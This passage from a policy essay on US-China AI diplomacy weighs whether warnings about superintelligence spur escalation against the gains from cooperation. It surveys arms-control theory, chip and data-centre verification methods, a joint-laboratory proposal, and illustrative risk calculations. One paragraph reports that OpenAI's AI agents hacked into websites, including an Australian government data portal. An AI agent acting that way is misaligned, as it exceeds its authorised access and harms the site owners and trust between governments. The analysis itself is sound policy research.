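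Still, the effect of engagement is very hard to isolate. Governments arrange talks about AI when it is advancing quickly, and rapid advances also attract investment, so talks and spending would rise together even if neither affected the other. Washington has also usually combined talks with new restrictions or accusations. If China builds more of its own chips in 2027, the rules of 16 November will be a much more likely cause than the meeting on 19 November, but nobody will be able to separate their effects completely.

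Ordinary variation could also hide a modest effect. Suppose Chinese spending on AI normally grows by 20 to 60 percent a year, depending on chip supply and investor confidence. Nobody would notice if a summit added five percentage points. Military spending is secret, and a decision made in Beijing in November 2026 might not appear in any budget until 2028.

A rough calculation shows how much the lack of visible acceleration should count. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that official talks make China speed up. Suppose also that there is a 40 percent chance a clear sign would have appeared by now if talks have this effect, and a 10 percent chance a misleading sign would have appeared if they don't. Seeing no sign should lower the person's estimate to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 22 percent. These numbers are invented, but many other reasonable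 numbers would also justify only a modest change.

The talks so far have also been a mild test of whether engagement causes escalation. American officials have discussed misuse, nuclear weapons, accident alerts and testing, but they don't appear to have given China's leaders a detailed private briefing on why superintelligence might be close and how one AI system could help build the next. The record is therefore fairly reassuring about more talks of the same kind, but much less informative about a warning that contained new technical evidence. The closest Chinese precedent for such a warning is still AlphaGo, from which the government learned a great deal about what AI could do but almost nothing about how to control it.

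## Why cooperation may be out of reach, and what can be said in reply

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to build it more slowly. Sceptics of arms control expect that to continue. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It also complains that Washington is so protective of agreements that officials avoid confronting violators and keep obeying the terms long after the other side has stopped.

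NIPP has in mind cases like the Soviet germ weapons programme, which grew for years under a treaty that banned it. But two governments might also fail to reach an agreement for reasons other than hostility, even if both feared losing control of AI.

### Relative losses

A government may turn down a deal that helps both countries if the deal helps its rival more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where U is the state's utility, V is what it gains, W is what its rival gains, and k is how much it minds the difference. Suppose an AI agreement is worth 2 to China and 4 to the United States. China's utility is then 2 − 2k, so it refuses if k is above 1.

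An agreement to slow down would raise this problem immediately, because if both countries slowed by the same amount, the United States would stay ahead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get one. American supporters of a slowdown make a deal harder to reach when they also promise to stay ahead. Dario Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

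The best reply is that a shared danger makes the difference in gains less important. If the same agreement also saved each country from an expected loss of 20, it would be worth 22 to China and 24 to the United States, and China would refuse only if k were above 11. But this reply works only if China's leaders believe they face that loss. If they don't, the United States would have to offer something that narrows the gap, such as more chips, and many Americans would consider that worse than no agreement.

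### The temptation to cheat

Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half speed. If one of them secretly continues at full speed for six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. A government that thinks such a lead could decide the contest has a strong reason to cheat and an equally strong reason to suspect its rival of cheating. RAND points out that a lead of only months could be an important advantage if progress at the top laboratories becomes much faster.

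However, the gain from cheating depends on how soon the other side notices. If it notices after one month and returns to full speed, the cheater has gained only two weeks. The gain also depends on what the agreement allows. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, observe that limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when no other state has any. Similarly, a country that secretly built a somewhat better AI system would gain less if its rival already had a strong one. An agreement that limits the speed of development is therefore easier to keep than a complete ban, unless AI has become so good at improving itself that a two-week lead quickly grows.

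### Inspection that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for failed arms control, fear of secret cheating, incomplete. A state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere. With enough monitoring, neither side would need to trust the other, and it would not matter whether either was aggressive. This answers NIPP's point about hostile states, but it doesn't explain why states so often refuse inspection.

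Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who visits a military base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs inspections that catch cheating often enough that states are better off complying, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned.

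An invented example shows how these requirements can conflict. State A inspects, and state B might cheat. They are competing over something worth 1 a month, or 100 in total if they discount the future by 1 percent a month. An all-out arms race would leave A with 50 and B with 40, and waste the other 10. Cheating reduces B's payoff by 0.5 a month and gives it a 10 percent chance each month of completing a weapon that would raise its share to 90. In Coe and Vaynman's equations, B keeps the agreement only if A has at least a 39 percent chance each month of catching it cheating.

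Now suppose that perfect inspection would shift 10 points from B to A in any later conflict, and that weaker inspection would shift proportionately less. A must then catch cheating at least 44 percent of the time, but above 55 percent it would learn so much that no terms could keep both states in the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible between those two rates. If perfect inspection would shift 20 points instead, A must catch cheating at least 50 percent of the time but would learn too much above 28 percent, so no agreement is possible.

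Faster technology makes this worse. If B's cheating had a 20 percent chance of success each month, A would have to catch it 94 percent of the time even if inspection revealed nothing else. With a shift of 10 points, no level of inspection would work. But when inspection reveals nothing except cheating, Coe and Vaynman prove that some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. A would know at once if B cheated, so A would be no worse off than without the agreement. Until B cheated, both would save the cost of an arms race.

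They find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the world, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count from outside, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

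This evidence is good, although a government that doesn't want an agreement can use spying as an excuse. The model also assumes that the inspecting state will respond when it catches cheating. If NIPP is right that Washington tends to ignore violations, better inspection alone will not make an agreement work.

### Data centres and model weights

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. The plants that produce the material are large, slow and few. Making a bomb from it is a small job that a state could do quickly at many military bases, so inspectors enforcing the second ban would have to search many more places and see many more secrets.

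Large data centres resemble the plants because they take years to build, use as much electricity as a city, and are hard to hide. Model weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned, resemble the bombs. They fit on a few hard drives, and anyone who has them can copy them and run the system elsewhere. Inspectors could never prove that a country had no hidden copy. An agreement would therefore have a better chance if it limited the training of new systems in large data centres rather than the possession of existing ones.

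Someone looking at a data centre from outside can't tell what it is doing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a more powerful model in the afternoon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general problem that states may want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Inspectors would need to look inside a data centre to check that it was running chatbots and not training a superintelligence.

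*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors, once inside, could learn about the installed hardware and its weaknesses, and about the building's security systems. They might also see the company's training methods or its customers' data. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less dangerous for a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites, because less is secret there. By that standard, the same inspections would be more dangerous for China than for the United States, although the difference is shrinking as American AI companies do more work for US national security agencies.

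### Which verification methods exist

Scott Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) and says nobody yet knows what is technically possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, gives the fullest list of options. They think states could eventually combine security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. But they add that many of these technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

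| Method | What it could show | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | Yes |
| Checks on chip sales and shipments | How many advanced chips a country has | Yes, but smugglers evade them |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Whether a company follows its own safety rules | Yes, at Anthropic, but not between rival states |
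| Chip location software | Which country a chip is in | Yes, in a form that owners can choose not to use |
| Mathematical proof of how a company trained a model | Whether the company used the data and computing power it declared | In research, not for the largest models |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether a data centre is training a large model | Mostly as designs |
| Chips that enforce a treaty's limits | Whether a chip is obeying the agreed rules | As designs, though some chips can certify the software they run |

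The methods that work today can count data centres and chips fairly well without revealing much, but they provide little information about what the chips are doing. Embedded evaluators could discover almost any breach, but they would have to see much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants independent experts to have "ongoing, employee-like access" to every leading AI company, and Anthropic has started working with some. But China would hardly give foreigners that access to DeepSeek, and Washington would not give it to Chinese experts at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can therefore make an American company's promises more credible to other American companies, but they can't yet make a government's promises more credible to a rival government.

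The unfinished devices are more promising between rivals because they are meant to confirm that a state is keeping its promise without revealing anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. If engineers could build something similar for chips, it would directly weaken Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The two countries would also have to trust the device, since either might hide a flaw in it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

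### Safety research that helps a rival

Talks about safety can backfire even without a signed agreement, because some methods that make AI safer also make it more useful. RAND gives three examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It can teach Communist Party ideology just as well as respect for freedom and equality. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train it to carry them out. Mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's inner workings partly to check that it is safe, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. These help developers who lack computing power, including Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips.

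RAND also worries that a rival will take more risks with a system it trusts. American officials decided not to share nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. Similarly, if an AI system were more reliable, China's armed forces might use it in places where a mistake could start a war. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but thinks the delay could still matter.

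Bucknall and 21 colleagues identify four risks of joint work. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They then consider these risks in four areas of research.

| Area | An important risk | A safer topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Developers learn about a rival's chips, or hide a flaw in the tool | Confirming claims that both sides already know about |
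| Protocols and good practice | A country shapes the standard to favour its own companies | A shared definition of an AI incident |
| Shared infrastructure | The computers or software also speed up AI development | Software for running safety tests |
| Evaluations | Ways of drawing out a model's full ability also improve the model | Tests for false or biased answers |

They judge verification and protocols to be less challenging than the other two. Protocols mostly write down what both sides already know, so they reveal little. Verification can confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a company used, without improving any model. Evaluations are riskier than they look, because a technique for testing a model thoroughly can also help people get better results from it. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks.

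This ranking is based on reasoning, not on records of what joint projects have leaked. It also conflicts with RAND's preference for non-technical subjects. Like RAND, Bucknall and colleagues recommend protocols, so protocols are the obvious place to start. On verification, Bucknall and colleagues have the better argument, because two countries are unlikely to trust an inspection tool that only one of them helped to build.

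There is also less to protect than the debate suggests. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, including on AI safety. The United States could also learn from China. RAND points out that all three of China's AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing.

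### Domestic politics

An American president would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate for a treaty, and a later president could withdraw from it. The current president has publicly opposed a slowdown. In September 2026 Anton Leicht, Singer's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

Coe and Vaynman suspect that domestic politics gets too much of the blame for failed arms control. They think hawks can block agreements mainly because inspection is too weak to reassure them, so better inspection would also weaken the hawks. That may be true of legislators who worry about Chinese cheating, but better inspection would address only some of Trump's objections. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he opposes slowing AI development because he thinks the United States must keep its lead over China. Inspection could show him whether China had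 slowed down too, but he has also rejected what he calls "globalist" regulation.

Domestic politics can also change quickly. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. American voters would probably accept a slowdown. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites a poll from early October in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. It is less clear whether they care enough to vote on it.

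China's position may also change. Singer thinks Beijing's September rejection of a slowdown reflected its rivalry with the United States more than a permanent view, and that it may reconsider if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This seems plausible, because Beijing would have no reason to suspect an American trick in a Chinese company's own test results.

### Companies that governments do not fully direct

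Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, but private companies build most advanced AI, so a president can promise to slow down without being able to make the companies do so. Leicht warns that if one major developer refused, the world would face almost as much risk as before. The companies can't easily arrange a slowdown themselves, because they haven't agreed whether to limit a model's abilities, its computing power or something else. Some people also argue that the president could use competition law to stop them from coordinating at all.

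An agreement between two governments would also have to cover computers that their companies use in other countries. NDTV reports that Chinese companies can remotely rent advanced American chips in South-East Asian data centres, a loophole that Washington tried to narrow in November.

But governments have more control over AI companies than this suggests. Only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful models, and all of them depend on chips that very few factories can make. Sheehan describes how China has required companies to register and test models, and thinks it did so without dramatically slowing innovation. The United States has no comparable system, but it could create one by law. Many of the people who build AI would welcome that. According to Leicht and Singer, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to deliberately slow the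 automation of AI research. Private ownership therefore doesn't make a treaty impossible, but it is a reason for governments to pass laws before they sign one.

### Keeping a lead instead

If cooperation is hopeless, the United States could try to stay far enough ahead to be careful without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence within about a decade and thought the free world had to build it before China did. He argued that a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would leave time to solve safety problems at the most dangerous moment. He therefore wanted the laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and he imagined that once America was clearly winning, it could offer its rivals a deal.

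Amodei made a similar argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), that denying China millions of chips could give the United States and its allies a long-lasting lead. His company, Anthropic, developed the argument in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (2026). It calls computing power the most important ingredient of advanced AI and says democracies already have much more of it, so their main task is to avoid wasting that advantage.

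This strategy requires no trust or inspectors, and a country that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. But Kumari reports that Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down on their own. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is only a few months, the United States can't delay that long without being overtaken.

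Leads are also hard to keep. NDTV reports that Chinese models have kept narrowing the gap despite the chip controls. If Washington tightens the controls, Beijing can restrict the rare earths that go into American missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components.

Trying to keep a lead could also cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) warn, as Katzke and Futerman do, that a country about to lose the race may attack first. They also expect both sides to neglect safety in the meantime. If an out-of-control system were also the most powerful weapon in the world, neither government could stop it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks two questions that supporters of a large lead need to answer: how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume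 the United States would still control such a powerful system.

Aschenbrenner's supporters could reply that a large lead makes racing unnecessary, because the leader no longer has to hurry. That is true if the leader slows down, but a government that has told its voters that China must never catch up will find it hard to give up part of its lead for safety. A lead is useful mainly to a country that has decided in advance how it will use the time. China Books Review's *Before parity* takes a middle position, recommending a strategy of "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation", in which the United States uses the period before China catches up to shape norms, without rushing to exploit an advantage that is probably temporary.

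### Proposals for cooperation

The most modest proposal is Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and talks help both do it better. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus. He also insists that China must not use the talks to trade more safety for more chips, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. If such a trade were all Beijing wanted, he would walk away from the talks. He admits that the approach may not be enough.

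Amodei's September plan starts with embedded evaluators, continues with limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He calls this approach pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still wants to keep the chip controls while the United States seeks China's cooperation.

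A conditional treaty would be stricter. Each side's limits would take effect only when the other side's did, and would lapse if inspectors found a serious breach. The two governments could also negotiate the terms now and agree to activate them later, for instance after an AI system caused a major accident. josefely sketches a scenario of this kind, which begins after such a warning. Preparing early would give frightened leaders a text and some tested equipment, so they wouldn't have to start arguing about definitions during a crisis.

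The most ambitious proposal is Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory. They think AI disarmament would fail because AI has such valuable civilian uses. Giving up missiles frees money for hospitals, while a country that gives up advanced AI may also lose the medicines and wealth the AI would have produced. But software, unlike missiles, can be shared without the giver losing its own copy, and if both countries had the same model, neither would dominate.

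They would therefore merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI with DeepSeek, and call the result OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into it so that it could hire the best researchers and buy the most computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can't run many copies.

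The argument against disarmament is too broad. A treaty could prohibit superintelligence and still allow AI that designs medicines, although inspectors would have trouble telling the two apart. A joint laboratory with the world's best researchers and computers might reach superintelligence sooner than either country would alone. It would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but its researchers would still have to work out how to control what they built.

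### Which obstacles defeat which proposals

| Proposal | Relative losses | Cheating and weak verification | Help to a rival | Politics and companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel | Small problem | Small problem | Manageable with careful choice of topics | Manageable |
| Global pacing, with chip controls | Probably defeats it | Defeats strict limits for now | Small problem | Serious |
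| Conditional treaty | Serious but negotiable | Defeats it for now | Manageable | Serious |
| Joint laboratory | Mostly solved | Defeats it | Defeats it | Defeats it |

Safety in parallel survives the infeasibility objection because it requires no promises that either country could break, and it lets each keep its most sensitive methods to itself. A defender of the infeasibility view would point out that it also leaves both countries free to race. Its value therefore depends on whether better tests and a clearer view of the rival's precautions make a race less dangerous, even if they don't end it.

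The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei thinks a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Under global pacing, China would therefore have to accept the American lead, the chip controls and a limit on its own speed all at once. Its leaders have little reason to agree unless they become much more afraid of losing control. The proposal would be more realistic if Washington were willing to ease some controls in return for limits it could check, but Sheehan warns against this kind of bargain. His objection is strong when China offers only vague promises about safety, though much weaker when inspectors can measure what China has given up.

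Weak verification prevents a conditional treaty today. Satellites could help enforce a ban on new giant data centres, but not a limit on what existing ones do. This obstacle is more likely to change than most, because engineers can work on it before any government agrees to a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues also consider verification one of the safer subjects for joint research. If verification devices work, relative losses and domestic politics would still make a treaty difficult, but sceptics could no longer argue that nobody would know if China cheated.

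The joint laboratory deals best with relative losses, since both countries would get the same model. But Goldstein and Salib proposed it to stop a country from sharing an inferior model and keeping a better one secret, and it doesn't do that. Either government could send its second-best researchers to OpenSeek and keep the best for a hidden project. To prevent this, each would have to monitor the other's data centres almost as closely as under a treaty, and a country that could monitor its rival that closely would no longer need to share its best technology with it.

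## How to weigh escalation against the gains from cooperation

It is hard to fully accept both objections to engagement, that it would cause escalation and that cooperation is infeasible. The escalation objection is right only if the rival believes a warning and acts on it. The infeasibility objection often depends on the rival being too suspicious to be moved by anything it hears. If China's leaders dismiss whatever American officials tell them about AI, they won't sign a treaty, but a warning won't make them start a crash programme either.

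The tension disappears if the infeasibility view doesn't depend on suspicion. Two governments might believe everything they tell each other and still fail to agree, because neither can check what the other's data centres are doing. Both objections are also correct if a rival believes only half of a warning, accepting that superintelligence would be powerful but feeling sure that its own engineers could control it. The warning then makes the rival race harder and gives it no reason to hold back.

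A warning about AI risk is less likely to make a rival speed up than it may seem, because a rival that already believed AI was powerful has no new reason to do so. Both objections hold only if the warning itself convinces the rival that AI is powerful but fails to convince it that AI is dangerous.

Some of China's advisers disagree with the Americans about how to respond to AI, but they haven't dismissed the danger. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, sounded close to believing only in the technology's power when he rejected American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount", he said, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. But he also thought restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan, who chaired the session,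 warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

### A formula for the comparison

Engagement can make restraint more likely and also make a faster race more likely. It lowers the overall risk of disaster if:

r × B + N > f × H

- r is how much engagement adds to the chance of restraint.
- B is how much restraint would reduce the risk of disaster.
- N is how much engagement reduces the risk without any restraint, for instance by helping leaders to recognise an accident.
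- f is how much engagement adds to the chance of a faster race.
- H is how much a faster race would increase the risk of disaster.

The estimates should include only the changes that engagement causes. If a rival has a 40 percent chance of racing faster without a warning and a 45 percent chance with one, f is 5 percentage points, not 45. Much of a warning's content will reach the rival anyway. VOA reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay in November 2026 called "Superintelligence is Arriving", which warned that humanity could lose control. Officials in Beijing could read it as easily as those in Washington. An ambassador who repeated its message in private would add little to either r or f.

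### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the risk of an AI disaster is 10 percent at the present pace, 14 percent in a faster race and 5 percent under restraint. Restraint then lowers the risk by 5 points (B), and a faster race raises it by 4 (H). Engagement adds 8 points to the chance of restraint. It also adds 20 points to the chance of a faster race if the rival isn't already aware of AI's power, and nothing if it is.

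The gain from restraint is 0.08 × 5, or 0.4 points of risk. The loss from a faster race is 0.20 × 4, or 0.8 points, but only if the rival was unaware. If there is a 50 percent chance that it was already aware, the expected loss is also 0.4 points, and engagement breaks even.

An opponent may reply that an 8-point increase in the chance of restraint is far too hopeful. If engagement adds only 2 points, the gain falls to 0.1 points, and the rival has to be 87.5 percent likely to be aware already. An incident channel that reduced the risk by 0.2 points without any restraint would raise the gain to 0.3 points and lower the required likelihood to 62.5 percent. The table shows the change in the risk of disaster in percentage points, so negative numbers mean lower risk.

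| Chance that the rival is already aware | 8 points of restraint | 2 points | 2 points and an incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 75% | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 90% | −0.32 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| 100% | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| **Break-even** | **50%** | **87.5%** | **62.5%** |

A figure like 0.2 could come from preventing wars that start by accident. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one country's AI system accidentally attacks the other's infrastructure, and a 4 percent chance that such an accident leads to a war as bad as an AI disaster. The risk of such a war is then 0.4 percent, and a channel that prevented half of those wars would reduce that risk by 0.2 percentage points.

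The example also leaves out the fear that the rival will win. An American might consider a safe Chinese victory a tenth as bad as a disaster, and think that a faster race would make such a victory 10 percentage points more likely. That adds one point to H, which raises the first break-even figure from 50 to 60 percent.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest on awareness. China's leaders already know that AI is powerful, so 95 percent seems a reasonable figure for a general warning. The expected loss is then only 0.04 points, and even 2 points of restraint would outweigh it.

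But a detailed briefing on when or how AI might improve itself could make even an aware rival speed up. If it added 3 points to the chance of a faster race, the loss would be 0.12 points, more than the 0.1 gained from 2 points of restraint. A government therefore has to judge how aware the rival already is of each thing it plans to disclose.

There is less evidence on how strongly an unaware rival would react. Earlier talks produced no clear acceleration in China, but a modest one would have been hard to see, and China was already aware at the time. The 20 points are a guess that probably favors the escalation objection.

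At present, a 2-point increase in the likelihood of restraint is easier to defend than an 8-point increase. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published just before the November summit. Narrower restraint may have better prospects, since Gao's remarks suggest that some Chinese advisers could accept limits on systems that rewrite their own goals. If such limits brought only half the benefit of general restraint, but engagement made them 6 points more likely, the gain would be 0.06 × 2.5, or 0.15 points.

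Nobody can measure the risks of 10, 14 and 5 percent, but the break-even point without the incident channel depends only on the ratio of B to H. Halving all three risks would leave it at 50 percent. People who disagree about how likely disaster is can therefore still both support engagement, provided that they agree on how much restraint would help compared with how much a faster race would hurt. However, an opponent who thinks that a faster race would double the risk to 20 percent has good reason to be more cautious. H would then be 10 points, and even with 8 points of restraint, the break-even point would be an 80 percent chance that the rival is aware.

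### The cost of silence

The 10 percent in the example is the risk if nobody engages, which may be higher than today's risk. Sheehan expects that without engagement, each side will assume the worst about the other's safety work. If so, both have a reason to hurry.

Suppose that talks would correct such assumptions and so make an aware rival 5 points less likely to race faster. That would lower the risk by 0.2 points if the rival is aware, and by nothing if it isn't, because a government that considers AI unimportant doesn't worry about its rival's laboratories. The break-even point would fall from 50 to 40 percent with 8 points of restraint, and from 87.5 to 70 percent with 2. This effect can be counted as a benefit of talking or as a cost of silence, but not both.

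A lack of communication between rival governments is most dangerous during an accident. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't under deliberate attack. Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China would have more, and its leaders might have only hours to decide how to respond.

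Against this, a government that says nothing keeps the choice to speak later, and one that has spoken can't take it back.

### Why irreversible steps should come later

A government should begin with steps it can reverse, such as meetings, and use them to learn about the rival. If it reveals how an AI system improves itself, it can't take that knowledge back.

Suppose a detailed briefing would lower the risk of disaster by 1 point if the rival took the danger seriously, and raise it by 1.5 points if the rival noticed only AI's power. If the two are equally likely, giving the briefing today raises the risk by 0.25 points on average. If the government instead spends a year on ordinary talks, correctly learns four times out of five which kind of rival it faces, and gives the briefing only when the talks indicate that the rival would take the danger seriously, the risk falls by 0.25 points on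 average. Even if the delay reduced the briefing's benefit by a fifth, from 1 point to 0.8, the risk would still fall by 0.17 points.

Four out of five may be optimistic, since a rival might understand the danger perfectly and still decide to race.

Waiting can be irreversible too. If the delay removed more than about five eighths of the briefing's benefit, the gain from waiting would disappear, which could happen if superintelligence were only a year or two away. This is a reason to start the modest steps immediately. RAND observes that a lack of earlier contact was an obstacle when the United States considered sharing nuclear locks with China and Pakistan, although other circumstances tended to favour sharing. It thinks even meetings that only repeat points of agreement could be useful preparation.

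Joint work on verification can also come before a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of the late Cold War, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out ways to measure each other's nuclear tests. The experiment helped progress on arms control, and neither side had to give up a weapon to take part.

### Forms of engagement compared

The judgements in the table assume that the rival, like China, already knows AI is powerful. If the rival did not know this, the warnings would be more likely to cause escalation.

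| Form | What it reveals about capability | Escalation risk | Benefit without trust | Can the sender undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General private warning | Little | Low | The rival may look harder at its own systems | No, but there is little to undo |
| Detailed briefing on how soon superintelligence could arrive, and how | A great deal | High | Some, if it includes evidence of AI escaping control | No |
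| Track 2 dialogue | Little, if the experts avoid unpublished methods | Low | Each side learns what the other understands | Meetings can stop |
| Incident channel | Little, unless an alert describes the system | Very low | Leaders are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | Yes |
| Shared protocols and definitions | Almost nothing new | Very low | Better rules in both countries | Yes |
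| Exchange of tests and safety methods | Some | Moderate | Safer systems in both countries | No |
| Joint research on verification | Something about chips and data centres | Low to moderate | Better tools for checking claims at home | Only partly |
| Treaty to slow development | Potentially a great deal, through inspections | Low while it lasts, high if it collapses | Little | Either side can leave, but can't recover the lost time |

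The incident channel and shared protocols are the best first steps, although an incident channel is useful only if the other side answers. Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Because such a channel is easy to undo, it is safe to create but may fail in the crisis it was built for.

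The details of the new AI channel could make it more dependable. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked who would sit at each end. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, wants the two countries to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report, according to Free Press Journal. Doing so would reveal nothing about anyone's best model. To help officials prepare for the calls they might have to make, experts from both countries could work together on scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Kitsch Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios of this kind are still lacking.

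Exchanging tests and safety methods is riskier but could achieve more. Sheehan gives the example of a method that makes a model 25 percent safer. If "safer" means a lower chance of disaster, and the rival's own systems account for 4 of the 10 points of risk, the method would remove 1 point if the rival adopted it, or an expected half point if the chance of adoption were even. Even half a point is more than the 0.4 points gained from 8 points of restraint, and the exchange requires no promise from anyone. These estimates are too high if greater reliability leads the rival to use its systems in more dangerous places.

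Some topics are safer to cooperate on than others. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in jointly evaluating the software that monitors an AI system while it runs than in jointly testing the system itself. Countries could also agree on common standards for protecting model weights from theft, as long as each keeps its own security measures secret. Where even that seems too risky, Sheehan suggests that experts discuss their general approach to testing instead of the tests themselves.

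### Message, messenger and privacy

How a government delivers a warning can matter more than how aware the rival is. The next table keeps the risks of 10, 14 and 5 percent and changes only the rival's reactions, which are all invented.

| Warning | Points added to restraint | Points added to a faster race, if the rival is unaware | Awareness needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 20 | 50% |
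| Explains why control could fail and leaves out forecasts | 8 | 10 | 0% |
| Stresses that the winner will dominate | 2 | 30 | 92% |
| Comes from an official who also defends chip controls | 3 | 20 | 81% |
| Comes from the rival's own scientists, after they repeat an experiment | 12 | 20 | 25% |
| Is public instead of private | 10 | 30 | 58% |

The second row describes a warning that breaks even although it is certain that the rival knew nothing about AI's power. This warning need not be more persuasive than the original, but it gives the rival fewer reasons to compete. A government can easily make this improvement because it needs nobody else's agreement.

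A government has less control over who the rival listens to. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the American side of the official dialogue, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men are senior enough to get their presidents' attention. But when Bessent returned from Shenzhen in November, he said in a single interview that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chinese officials who hear him warn of AI's dangers could reasonably wonder whether he is trying to reduce those dangers or protect America's lead.

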